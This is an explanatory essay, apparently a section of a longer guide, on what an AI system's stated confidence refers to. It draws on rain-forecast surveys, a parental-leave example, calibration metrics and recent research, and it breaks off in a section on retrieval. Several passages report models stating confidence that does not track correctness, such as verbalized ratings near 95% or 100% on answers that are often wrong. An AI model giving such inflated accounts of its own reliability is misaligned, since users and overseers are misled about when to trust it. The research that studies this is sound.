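# What an AI system's stated confidence refers to: the answer, the retrieval, the task or the system's competence

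## What a stated confidence leaves out

Many AI systems that answer questions also give a stated confidence, which is a percentage, a word such as "high" or a coloured bar showing how sure they are. A percentage is the chance of something, but the reply seldom specifies what. It could be the chance that the answer is true, that the system found the right document, that a task it has begun will succeed, or that the system generally does well on questions of this kind. Weather forecasters had the same problem with the probability of rain long before chatbots existed.

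### The probability of rain

The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965. Officially, "30%" means a 30% chance that measurable precipitation will fall at a given point in the forecast area during a stated period. Some meteorologists wanted to drop these numbers because they believed the public did not understand them. Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), in *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, pointed out that these critics had never distinguished between misunderstanding the probability and misunderstanding the event it refers to.

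Murphy and colleagues gave their questionnaire to 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them college students who had answered an advertisement in a campus newspaper. Asked what the percentage in an 80% forecast meant, 90% picked the right reading, but they disagreed about which event a forecast referred to. Only 39% took a 30% forecast to be about any one point, such as their own house, while 56% took it to be about rain somewhere in the area. These readings can imply very different probabilities. If the area had just two towns with independent weather, a 30% chance of rain in each would mean a 51% chance of rain somewhere in the area. Dropping the number would not have helped, since only 28% chose the point reading when the forecast was "precipitation is likely today". The sample was small and, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledge, not representative. In their pre-tests, with 236 people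 elsewhere in the country, the point reading was more common, at 51%, though 43% still took the forecast to be about the area.

*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) reports a 2002 survey of passers-by in five cities: 103 people in New York, 117 in Amsterdam, 219 in Berlin, 203 in Milan and 108 in Athens. Respondents chose whether the forecast meant rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow. About two thirds of the New Yorkers chose days, which is what meteorologists mean. In the European cities only a fifth to a third did, and time was the most common choice. This matters because the time reading implies that it will certainly rain tomorrow and that only the duration is uncertain. Several people in New York and Berlin thought the forecast meant that three meteorologists in ten expected rain. People who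 had spent a larger share of their lives with such forecasts were only slightly more likely to choose days (the correlation was 0.2). The University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) still put the share of people who know what a 20% chance of rain refers to at about half.

The experts were sometimes no clearer. The Dutch weather service said on its website that its percentages expressed the meteorologist's degree of certainty, but then explained 30 to 70% as both "possible" and "in some places".

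Gigerenzer and colleagues agree with Murphy's group that the percentage itself is not the problem. Murphy's group blamed the definition of the event, whereas Gigerenzer's group blames a missing reference class, the set of cases that the percentage is a share of. They describe a psychiatrist who warned patients starting on Prozac of a 30 to 50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five in every ten patients would have one, but many patients thought something would go wrong in 30 to 50% of their own sexual encounters.

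The two questionnaires cannot settle this dispute because they test different parts of the forecast's meaning. "Rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow" specifies a class of days but not whether the rain has to fall at a particular location. Murphy's point reading specifies the location but no class of days. Someone could get either one right and the other wrong. It seems fairer to conclude that a forecast needs both an event and a class of cases, and the ordinary notation for conditional probability includes both.

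### The parts of a confidence statement

A complete confidence has the form P(target | information), the probability of the target given the information. The *target* is the event or proposition that the confidence is about. The *information* is whatever is treated as known, and it defines the reference class, the "cases like this one" that match on that information. Judging the number afterwards also requires a *success criterion*, a rule for deciding whether the target came true. For rain, the criterion is that a gauge shows at least a hundredth of an inch. The *signal* is the quantity from which the system computes the number.

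Target and success criterion are easy to confuse because a good criterion tracks its target closely. They differ when the judge knows less than the person who asked. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe a user who asks about phones, meaning land lines, and gets an answer about cellphones. A grader who sees only the question and the answer may well mark it correct, even though it doesn't answer the user's question.

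The information matters even when the wording of the target stays put. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, work with reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long stretch of working before they answer. Before the working, such a model can estimate only P(correct | question). Afterwards it can estimate P(correct | question, working, answer). Say that a model gets a certain question right in six attempts out of eight. Its confidence before an attempt should be 0.75. Once there is an answer on the page, 0.75 may be a poor estimate for it, because the answer is either one of the six or one of the two, and the working may show which. (Strictly the target has moved a little as well, from whatever answer the model will produce to the answer it did produce.)

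The distinction has practical consequences, at least for training. Finlay and colleagues trained models to give both numbers, scoring the earlier one against the success rate over all attempts and the later one against the result of the single attempt. On a set of mathematics problems, their smaller model's calibration error was 52.5% lower than with the best rival method, which used one number for everything.

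The signal, which is what a system computes its confidence from, differs from the other things a stated confidence leaves out because the number can be right or wrong whatever the signal is. But a good record for one signal doesn't show that another is reliable, even with the same model and the same target. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes the probabilities a language model assigns to the words it produces, the confidence it writes out when prompted, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. A model may do well on its word probabilities and badly on its written percentages, or the reverse. Most users see only the text, so a test of the word probabilities may give them no information about the percentage on their screen.

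A bare "95% confident" leaves out what the confidence refers to, which a single sentence can supply. In the experiments of *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a model sees its own earlier answer and chooses one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt specifies that each label "reflects the probability that the answer is correct".

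### Sixteen weeks

In this invented example, an employee asks a workplace assistant how much parental leave she gets and tells it to file the request. The assistant searches the company's documents, finds one, and replies, "Sixteen weeks. 95% confident." The table lists five things the 95% might refer to.

| Kind of confidence | Target | What would settle it | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | The answer follows from the document found | Reading the answer against the document | 0.95 |
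| Retrieval confidence | The document is the right one, and current | The personnel office's list of policies in force | 0.80 |
| Answer confidence | She gets sixteen weeks | Her entitlement under the policy in force | 0.78 |
| Task confidence | The assistant files the request properly | A valid request in the personnel system | about 0.70 |
| Competence confidence | The assistant gets leave questions right | Its record over all leave questions | 0.88 |

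The document is the right one with probability 0.80, and in that case the answer is correct with probability 0.95. If it is the wrong one, perhaps last year's policy, the answer may still be correct by luck, with probability 0.10. So the chance of a correct answer is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.78. The assistant files the request properly with probability 0.90 if the answer is correct and never otherwise, so the chance of a proper filing is 0.78 × 0.90 = 0.702.

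Only support reaches 0.95 in the table, and the reply is accurate as a statement about support. But the employee wants to know how long she can stay at home, and if she plans on sixteen weeks, she has a 22% chance of being wrong. How chatbot users like her interpret the 95% is an empirical question, and the rain surveys give some reason to expect misunderstandings.

P(answer correct | right document) is also 0.95. A developer who tests the assistant by giving it the correct policy each time will measure this probability, and may report it as the chance that the answer is correct. That is accurate only for someone who already knows that the document is right. Suppose the employee calls the personnel office and learns that the document is current. Her confidence in the answer should rise from 0.78 to 0.95, and her confidence in the filing from about 0.70 to 0.855. If the office tells her that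 the document is out of date, they should fall to 0.10 and 0.09, even though the assistant's reply is the same in both cases.

The 0.88 and the 0.78 do not conflict either. Both are probabilities of a correct answer, but the 0.88 is based only on the fact that somebody has asked about leave, while the 0.78 is also based on this particular question and its search, which went somewhat worse than usual. Similarly, a forecaster can say that it rains on a third of April days and that the chance of rain tomorrow is 10%.

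Somebody still has to decide what counts as a correct answer before any reply can be marked correct or incorrect. If the policy grants sixteen weeks on full pay and a further ten unpaid, a lenient judge may accept "sixteen weeks" where a strict one would not, and the two will arrive at different answer confidences for the same assistant.

### Calibration and its measures

No single outcome can show that a 95% was right or wrong, since a perfectly sound 95% fails one time in twenty. The test needs many replies. A confidence is *calibrated* if, among the cases given a confidence p, a fraction p come true:

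P(target comes true | stated confidence = p) = p, for every p in use.

If 78 of 100 replies marked 95% are correct, the assistant is overconfident by 17 points at that level. This idea of calibration comes from forecasting. Kalai and colleagues trace its strict form to A. P. Dawid, whose 1982 standard was that it should rain on about a fraction t of the days with a forecast of t.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) summarizes the comparison in one number. To calculate it, we sort the replies into bins of similar confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct replies, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. If we add another hundred replies marked 60% to the hundred above, and 60 of the new ones are correct, then ECE = 0.5 × |0.78 − 0.95| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.085. The result depends on how we choose the bins, and Sanz-Guerrero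 and von der Wense complain that researchers rarely justify that choice.

The *Brier score*, which needs no bins, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 if the target came true and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. For the hundred replies marked 95%, the score is 0.78 × 0.05² + 0.22 × 0.95² ≈ 0.20. If the assistant had marked them 78%, it would have been 0.78 × 0.22² + 0.22 × 0.78² ≈ 0.17. Statisticians call the Brier score proper, meaning that stating the true probability gives the best expected score.

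*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, which is how well confidences rank correct replies above incorrect ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct reply has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Suppose two correct replies have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two incorrect ones have 0.7 and 0.5. The correct reply has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC = 3/4 = 0.75. Random confidences would give 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would leave it unchanged but would make well-calibrated confidences too low.

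A system can easily be well calibrated without discriminating between its right and wrong answers. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) gives the example of a system that always reports its overall accuracy as its confidence. If our assistant printed "88%", its overall accuracy on leave questions, under every answer about leave, its ECE over those questions would be zero and its AUROC 0.5, but the employee would learn nothing about her sixteen weeks. According to the history in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), DeGroot and Fienberg had separated calibration from what they called refinement by 1983. Matta and colleagues also stress that a confidence is calibrated only relative to a set of questions. As with the rain forecasters, the result depends on the reference class. On questions like the employee's, where the assistant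 is right 78% of the time, the constant 88% is ten points too high.

An experiment by the same group illustrates how much the signal matters. They put 1,500 short factual questions to one language model and computed its confidence in three ways: from a percentage that the model wrote, from the probability it gave to the word "true" when asked to check its answer, and from the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed. The agreement signal had an AUROC of 0.825, and neither of the others reached 0.6. On a variant of ECE that squares the gaps before averaging them, where lower is better, agreement scored 0.25 and the other two 0.70 or worse. The model and the target were the same in all three cases. The experiment covered one model and one kind of question, and agreement requires sixteen answers where the others need one, so it would be rash to call agreement the best signal overall. But a reader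 who knew only that the model was "95% confident" could not tell which of these signals the figure came from, even though they performed very differently.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that all of these measures take the same two inputs for each case, a confidence and a judgment of correctness. Neither input specifies the target, so whoever judges correctness sets it by deciding what counts as correct.

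### "Confidence target" as a threshold

The word "target" has another use in this field. Kalai and colleagues (2025) propose that tests of language models state "explicit confidence targets", meaning a threshold t above which a model should answer and below which it should say "I don't know". A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected score for giving it is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is above t. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5 and 9 for t = 0.9. The 2025 paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), uses a clearer name for t, "correctness threshold".

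Other papers still use the older phrase, "confidence target", but with different meanings. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) uses it for the accuracy that a user demands over all the questions a model chooses to answer. This is less strict than a threshold on each answer. Two answers with probabilities 0.95 and 0.65 of being correct average 0.80, but the second would fail a threshold of 0.80. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the phrase for the number that a model learns to state during training, which is a mixture of its success rate on the question and the correctness of the particular answer.

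None of these is a target in the sense of the event that a confidence is about, and a threshold needs such an event too. Kalai's threshold concerns whether the answer is correct. At t = 0.75, the assistant should tell the employee "sixteen weeks", for an expected 0.78 − 0.22 × 3 = 0.12 points. At t = 0.9, it should decline. If it instead compared its 0.95 confidence for support with that threshold, it would answer and lose an expected 1.2 points.

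## Confidence in the answer

Answer confidence, one of the five kinds in the parental-leave table, is the probability that a particular answer is correct. "The answer" may refer to the exact words that a system wrote, what those words mean, one claim among several, or the whole reply. Each of these has its own probability, and the usual signals of confidence do not all estimate the same one.

### Strings, meanings, claims and replies

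Suppose we repeatedly ask a language model how much leave a company grants. It writes "sixteen weeks" 45% of the time, "16 weeks" 35% of the time and "twelve weeks" the remaining 20%. The string "sixteen weeks" then has a probability of 0.45, but its meaning has a probability of 0.80, because "16 weeks" means the same thing. Both numbers describe what the model tends to write, not the probability that the company grants sixteen weeks, and a model can write the same falsehood every time. They are useful signals of correctness only to the extent that models answer more consistently when they are right.

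Longer replies contain several claims. Suppose a reply makes ten independent claims, each with a 0.95 probability of being true. On average, 9.5 of them, or 95%, will be true, but the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. A reader who takes "95% confident" to mean that the reply contains no mistakes would be wrong about two times in five, even if the 95% is perfectly calibrated for single claims.

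If a reply makes ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the expected share of true claims is 95% whether or not the claims are independent. The chance that all ten are true is about 0.60 if they are independent, but it can be as low as 0.50 if no reply ever contains more than one mistake, or as high as 0.95 if the claims are always true or false together. Real replies probably fall between 0.60 and 0.95, since a model that has confused two people of the same name is likely to get several facts wrong at once.

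An answer can also be right when a claim that supports it is wrong. *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models* (Ishii, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that had to decide whether Quentin Tarantino or Akira Kurosawa won an Academy Award first. It correctly chose Kurosawa but dated his first award to 1980 instead of 1951. Its confidence was 0.8 in the answer and 0.3 in the claim about Kurosawa's award. These numbers are consistent because either year comes before Tarantino's award in 1994. In earlier work on the same set of Japanese questions, 31% of cases had a right answer based on wrong evidence.

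Ishii and colleagues had models state each piece of evidence separately, with a confidence for each. These confidences helped identify correct answers that had wrong evidence (AUROC up to 0.84), but splitting up the evidence did not by itself improve calibration. GPT-4.1-mini's ECE was 0.295 when it wrote a single confidence for all its evidence and 0.297 when it wrote one for each piece. The ECE fell to 0.172 when agreement among ten samples replaced the written confidences, and to 0.095 when token probabilities replaced them.

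### What the signals estimate

Most signals for answer confidence go back to methods from 2022 to 2024, which later work has combined and adjusted.

*Token probability* is the most direct measure of confidence in an answer. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the string. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the product is 0.486. The product shrinks as the string gets longer, so many researchers take the geometric mean instead, which here is 0.486^(1/3) ≈ 0.79. This makes answers of different lengths comparable, but the result is no longer the probability of any event.

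Even the plain product of the token probabilities can differ from how often the model gives the answer. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, point out that systems usually adjust the probabilities when generating text, for instance by choosing only among the most likely tokens, and that many strings with the same answer differ only in capitals and punctuation. They instead drew ten samples from Google's PaLM and measured confidence as the share that matched the model's main answer. On a set of trivia questions, this *agreement* measure had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.052, against 0.205 for the probability of the string.

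*Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, also uses samples but groups them by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. We add up the probabilities in each group to get p, then compute −Σ p ln p over the groups. The result is zero if every sample means the same thing and grows as the meanings spread out. In the leave example, the entropy of the three strings is 1.05, but that of the two meanings, with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, is 0.50. The entropy falls because grouping removes the uncertainty about whether to write "sixteen" or "16". However, the 0.50 describes the question rather than any one answer, so it is the same whether the system replies "sixteen weeks" or "twelve weeks", although the model is four times as likely to give the first. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang,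 Ni and colleagues, 2026) accordingly classes it as a question-level measure.

*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva et al., 2024) proposes *claim-conditioned probability*, a confidence score for a single claim inside a longer reply. Suppose a reply begins "The company grants sixteen", and at the last word the model gave "sixteen" a probability of 0.40, "16" 0.20, "twelve" 0.15 and "paid" 0.25. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, compares each alternative with the word in the reply. "Sixteen" and "16" make the same claim, "twelve" contradicts it, and "paid" would have started a different claim, so the calculation excludes it. The result is (0.40 + 0.20) / (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.15) = 0.80, compared with a token probability of 0.40. Multiplying these values across the claim's words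 gives the score for the whole claim. This score estimates how likely the model was to make this claim, given that it was making a claim of this kind, so it describes the model's writing rather than the company.

*P(True)* comes from a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. In the version that Cole and colleagues tested, the model first produces a list of possible answers. It then sees the list together with one proposed answer and has to judge whether the proposal is true, and the signal is the probability that it gives to the word "True". Here the prompt at least specifies the right target. Whether the number measures it well is another matter. In Cole's tests on PaLM, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probability of the string did (AUROC 0.71 against 0.84 on one set of questions). With newer models the two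 are closer. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, averaged over 11 models and found 0.73 for P(True) against 0.68 on science questions, and 0.80 against 0.84 on questions that included many obscure facts. (The 2022 paper also introduced P(IK), the probability that a model knows the answer, which depends on the question alone and so belongs with competence.)

A model can also write its confidence as a number, which researchers call *verbalized confidence*. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026), for instance, asks for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". This prompt specifies that the probability refers to the answer. But the model produces the digits as it does any other text, and nothing in the procedure ties them to how often such answers are correct unless training has done so.

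### When more than one answer is right

Agreement works as a signal because a model that has learned the answer should keep giving it. This reasoning fails if the question has several right answers. Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with headache drugs. A model asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol answers "acetaminophen" in 18 of 20 samples, so the agreement is 0.9. When asked to name an over-the-counter drug for a headache, it is again right in 18 of 20 samples, but six of the answers are acetaminophen and twelve are ibuprofen. The agreement is now only 0.3 for "acetaminophen" and 0.6 for "ibuprofen".

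To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues built a set of 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. A typical question asks for one person who received a certain award between two given years. Widening the range of years adds correct answers without otherwise changing the question. They tested 15 methods. The results for one model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, were as follows, in percent:

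| | 1 correct answer | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Agreement | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Semantic entropy, as a confidence | 60.8 | 57.9 | 49.7 | 45.2 |
| P(True) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Verbalized confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

Agreement was about 3 points above accuracy when a question had one correct answer, but 26 points below when it had six. Agreement therefore suggested lower confidence on the easier questions. Semantic entropy does no better, because it treats acetaminophen and ibuprofen as different meanings even when both are correct answers. The effect was also stronger in larger models. Between one and six correct answers, agreement fell by 15 points for the 70-billion-parameter model but by only 6 for the 8-billion-parameter model in the same family, probably because the larger model can produce more of the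 correct answers and alternates between them.

Verbalized confidence stayed close to 95% throughout, which was 47 points too high when there was one correct answer.

Wang and colleagues propose adding up the probabilities of the different answers that the model samples, so that acetaminophen and ibuprofen count together. They report better calibration on mixed sets of questions, and no real loss on questions with one answer. But the sum seems to measure something other than confidence in a particular answer. If a question has one right answer and a model gives each of two candidates a probability of 0.45, the sum is 0.90, but at most one candidate can be right. A high sum is evidence that the model has a few definite candidates, but it is evidence about a particular answer only if the candidates tend to be right or wrong together.

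### Ambiguous questions

Suppose that the employee from the earlier example asks only, "How much leave do I get?" She could mean parental leave, which is sixteen weeks, or annual holiday, which is 25 days. Cole and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about what a question means from uncertainty about the answer once the meaning is settled. The probability of an answer combines the two:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | reading) × P(reading | question),

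where the sum runs over the possible readings. If the model knows both policies perfectly but takes the question each way half of the time, then half of the samples will be "sixteen weeks" and half "25 days". Agreement is 0.5, although every sample is correct on its own reading and the model has nothing left to learn about the company's policies.

Models often pick one reading of an ambiguous question and stick to it, so they can appear more confident than they should. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single right answer, another accepts any of several, and the third lacks a necessary detail, as in "When was that building constructed?" with no building mentioned earlier. The three open models they tested, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, overwhelmingly answered the third kind as though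 the meaning were clear. If a model's sampled answers all settle on the same building, agreement will be high, but that doesn't show whether it is the building the user meant.

The scores for these confidences depend on what counts as success. Goloburda and colleagues counted any direct answer to an ambiguous question as a mistake and credited only requests for clarification. Confidence on these questions was therefore judged against whether the system should have answered, rather than whether its answer was true. A judge who knew what each user meant would mark some of the direct answers correct, which would change the scores for the same confidences.

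No method was best on every type of question. On questions with a single answer, methods that combine agreement with token probabilities did best. When several answers were right, methods based on token probabilities alone could do better. On ambiguous questions, verbalized confidence ranked first for the largest of the three models and second for the next largest. On a mixture of all three types, agreement alone was often the best choice, despite its faults on two of them. That fits the earlier work of Cole and colleagues, who recommended agreement for ambiguous questions after having the model write out an interpretation before each answer.

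Treating ambiguous questions separately would help, but systems have had difficulty identifying them. In a set where 53% of the questions were ambiguous, the best of Cole and colleagues' methods classified 58% correctly, compared with 53% for calling every question ambiguous. They suggest that perhaps all questions are somewhat ambiguous, since people rarely leave out information on purpose.

### The text before the answer

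A token probability is the probability of a string given the text before it, so it can change even when the question and the answer stay the same. Kim and Kang measured how much this matters for the common question of whether token probabilities or verbalized confidences are better. They asked five open models for an answer and a probability on four sets of questions, giving 20 combinations of model and question set. They kept each answer, its verbalized confidence and the judgment of whether it was correct fixed, and recomputed the answer's token probability after different prompts, including the bare question and the original request for a guess and a probability.

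With the bare question, verbalized confidence and token probability differed in ECE by 0.304 on average, and switching to the original prompt changed that difference by 0.287. For AUROC, the average difference was 0.145 and the switch changed it by 0.189. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the switch clearly changed which signal had the lower ECE. Two careful researchers could disagree about which signal ranks answers better if they used different prompts. Verbalized confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702, while token probability averaged 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt.

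Most of the change came from the instructions, not from asking for a confidence. A prompt that only requested a short answer eliminated the advantage of verbalized confidence in AUROC. This is probably because a model given a bare question tends to begin a full sentence, so a two-word answer is an improbable string no matter how confident the model is in its content. Consistent with this, when Kim and Kang used multiple-choice questions that the models answered with a letter, the shift in AUROC was small (0.043), and which signal was better never changed.

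The average token probability rose from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 after the original prompt. A system that withholds answers below 0.5 would therefore behave very differently depending on which prompt its developers used to compute the probability. If the system is deciding whether to give an answer, Kim and Kang advise developers to use the token probability under the prompt that produced it. They also offer a reporting checklist, which a later section covers. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, found something similar in models that answer questions about images. While the answers stay identical, confidence computed from inside the model can change, and can even come to rank wrong answers above right ones.

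### Changing the words and changing the answer

Confidence in an answer should depend on the answer, not on irrelevant wording. Xia and colleagues turned this into three tests. *Robustness* means that confidence stays the same when we reword the instructions but the model gives the same answer, for example when we change "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". *Stability* means that confidence stays the same across answers that differ in wording but not in meaning. *Sensitivity* means that confidence changes when the answer's meaning changes. A perfect score on each test is 1.

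Ordinary measures can miss a complete failure of sensitivity. Xia and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulation of 100,000 questions of varying difficulty. They gave one imaginary estimator perfect knowledge of how hard each question was but no access to the answers. Its ECE of 0.01 and AUROC of 0.83 would be excellent for a real system, but its sensitivity was zero because it would assign the same confidence to a right answer and a wrong answer to the same question.

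They then tested ten methods on 11 models, leaving out agreement because the tests themselves compare several samples. Nearly all the methods were robust and stable, and most had very low sensitivity. On the science questions, verbalized confidence scored 0.99 for robustness, 1.00 for stability and 0.03 for sensitivity. On the questions about obscure facts, its sensitivity was 0.07. The models wrote nearly the same number whatever answer they had given.

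The sensitivity score has a weakness that does not show up in the simulation. It rises with any difference in confidence between answers with different meanings, but "Lyon" and "Nice" are both wrong as capitals of France and should both get a confidence near zero. Acetaminophen and ibuprofen should also get about the same confidence as each other. So even a perfect estimator would score below 1 on real questions, and a random one scores 0.18 because its confidence varies arbitrarily. This weakness does not fully explain verbalized confidence's low scores, since P(True) reached 0.18 and 0.25 on the same two sets of questions while remaining nearly as stable.

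Kim and Kang have more direct evidence, because they tested whether correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. They put an answer into the model's reply and had the model write only the probability. The correct answer received just 0.056 more, on average, than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. In 46% of the pairs the two answers got the same number, and in 22% the wrong answer got the higher one. Writing a correct answer in its standard form instead of an accepted alternative raised the confidence by 0.114, twice the effect of being correct. The answer did affect the confidence, since one taken from an unrelated question got only 0.183 on average. But the confidence seems to have depended more on whether the answer was of a suitable kind than on whether it was true.

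On questions that a model had got wrong, it also assigned slightly more confidence to its own wrong answer than to another model's wrong answer (by 0.044), and about as much as to the correct one. Nobody had told the model which answer was its own, so it may have found that answer more plausible, which would also explain why it had given it.

### Commitment and correctness

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that verbalized confidence mainly reflects whether the model will commit to its answer, rather than whether the answer is correct. In his experiments, a model answered a question and then rated its confidence in a separate step. Later it was shown its answer again and had to either commit to it, which meant a fictitious user would receive it, or abstain with "I don't know". The prompt asking for its confidence did not mention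 this later choice.

For each signal, Kumaran calculated one AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones and another for separating the answers that the model kept from those it withheld. Over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale, verbalized confidence predicted whether the model kept its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, by 0.16 on average. For token probabilities, the average difference was 0.015 in the four models that answer without reasoning first, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In those models, token probabilities also predicted correctness better, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, against 0.53 to 0.65 for a verbal rating on a ten-point scale. The questions were multiple-choice, so the choice of prompt, which matters so much in Kim and Kang's free-text experiments, is unlikely to explain the result. *Causal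 Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, an earlier paper by Kumaran and others, had already found that verbalized confidence helps to predict abstention even when token probabilities are taken into account.

If models acted on their confidence, it would tend to predict their choices better than it predicted correctness. For example, if a model withheld every answer to which it gave less than 50%, its confidence would predict its choices perfectly (AUROC 1), however well or badly it predicted correctness. Kumaran tried to rule this explanation out by removing from verbalized confidence whatever could be predicted from token probability, which he used as a stand-in for the model's evidence about the answer. The remainder still predicted the model's choice (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). He concludes that verbalized confidence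 contains a separate component that concerns commitment rather than truth.

He also examined the internal activity of one of the models, Gemma 4. Using the activity immediately after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, a simple classifier predicted whether the model would later commit with an AUROC of 0.94. The best AUROC for predicting whether the answer was correct was about 0.66. Shifting the activity in a direction associated with low verbalized confidence, but not with low token probability, made the model abstain more often. So the disposition to commit or abstain is already present when the model finishes its answer, and it shares at least part of its basis with verbalized confidence.

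However, the analysis of the remainder is less decisive than it looks. The model may estimate, with errors, whether it is right, and use the same faulty estimate for both the number it writes and its choice. The errors would then predict the choice, because they influence it, but they would not predict correctness, because they are errors. This is the pattern Kumaran found. His experiments show that verbalized confidence is a better guide to what the model will do than to whether it is right, but not that it is anything other than an estimate of being right. Kumaran accepts that a subjective estimate can be inaccurate and still count as confidence. For the employee planning her leave, it makes little difference whether the 95% measures commitment or is a bad estimate of correctness.

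### What a defender of verbalized confidence can reply

Verbalized confidence contains information about correctness. Its AUROC, which would be 0.5 by chance, ranged from 0.51 to 0.77 in Kumaran's experiments and averaged 0.70 in Kim and Kang's. It is also the only signal available for many commercial systems, which do not reveal their token probabilities, and it takes far less computation than drawing ten or twenty samples.

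The comparison with token probability also differs for reasoning models. In Kumaran's tests, verbalized confidence was the better guide to correctness in four of the seven cases that allowed a comparison. A reasoning model's working usually settles the answer before the model writes it, so the final token has a probability close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. Any doubts are in the working, and a model that rereads the working before stating its confidence can take them into account. Since reasoning models are now common, this is probably the best argument for verbalized confidence. But the same models still showed a median difference of 0.16 between predicting commitment and predicting correctness, so reasoning does not seem to bring the stated number any closer to its stated target.

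Kim and Kang's results offer only limited support for stated confidence, because the choice of prompt may explain some of the favourable comparisons as well as some of the unfavourable ones. Token probability outperformed stated confidence under the prompt they recommend for a system deciding whether to give its own answer. Their main experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, their largest model had 72 billion, and none of the models reasoned before answering, so it is unclear how far the results apply to the largest current systems.

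A defender can also say that overconfidence is easy to correct. If answers marked 95% are right only half of the time, a developer can display 50% instead. This would correct the large calibration errors in Wang and colleagues' experiments, provided that users ask questions similar to those the developer tested. It would not improve the ranking of answers, which depends on the model giving different numbers to right and wrong ones. Training may help the model do this. Finlay and colleagues reduced calibration error in mathematics by training models on the outcomes of individual attempts, and Kumaran suggests training the internal state from which both the number and the decision to commit seem to arise. Without such training, some models' ratings vary very little. When Kumaran asked Gemma 4 to rate its answers to a set of difficult science and mathematics questions from 0 to 100, more than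 98% of its ratings were 100, though more than half of its answers were wrong.

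## Confidence in the retrieval and in the sources' support

The workplace assistant in the parental-leave example looks up a document before it answers, so its reply can be wrong even if it reads the document perfectly. Most such systems use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). The developer cuts documents into short passages. When a user asks a question, a program called a retriever scores the passages by how well they match the question and puts the best few into the language model's prompt. The model then writes an answer, but it can still draw on what it learned in training, so a passage in the prompt may have had little influence on the answer.

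### Four targets under one label

A label such as "high confidence" or "well sourced" on a RAG answer could refer to any of the following.

| Target | Usual signal | What would settle it | Failure the signal does not detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance: the passage is about the question | Similarity between passage and question | A reader's judgment of the topic | The passage lacks the answer, or gives an old one |
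| Sufficiency: the passages contain enough to answer | A model's rating of the question and passages | Whether someone could answer from the passages alone | The answer in the passages is false |
| Support: the answer follows from the passages | An entailment or grounding check | Reading the answer against the passages | The passages are false or out of date |
| Source truth: the passages are true and current | The publisher, the date, a list of valid documents | The facts, such as the policy in force | The passages do not answer the question, or the model misread them |

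In this reference, retrieval confidence requires all of relevance, sufficiency and source truth. Some systems add several of these signals into a single score, which causes problems that a later section covers.

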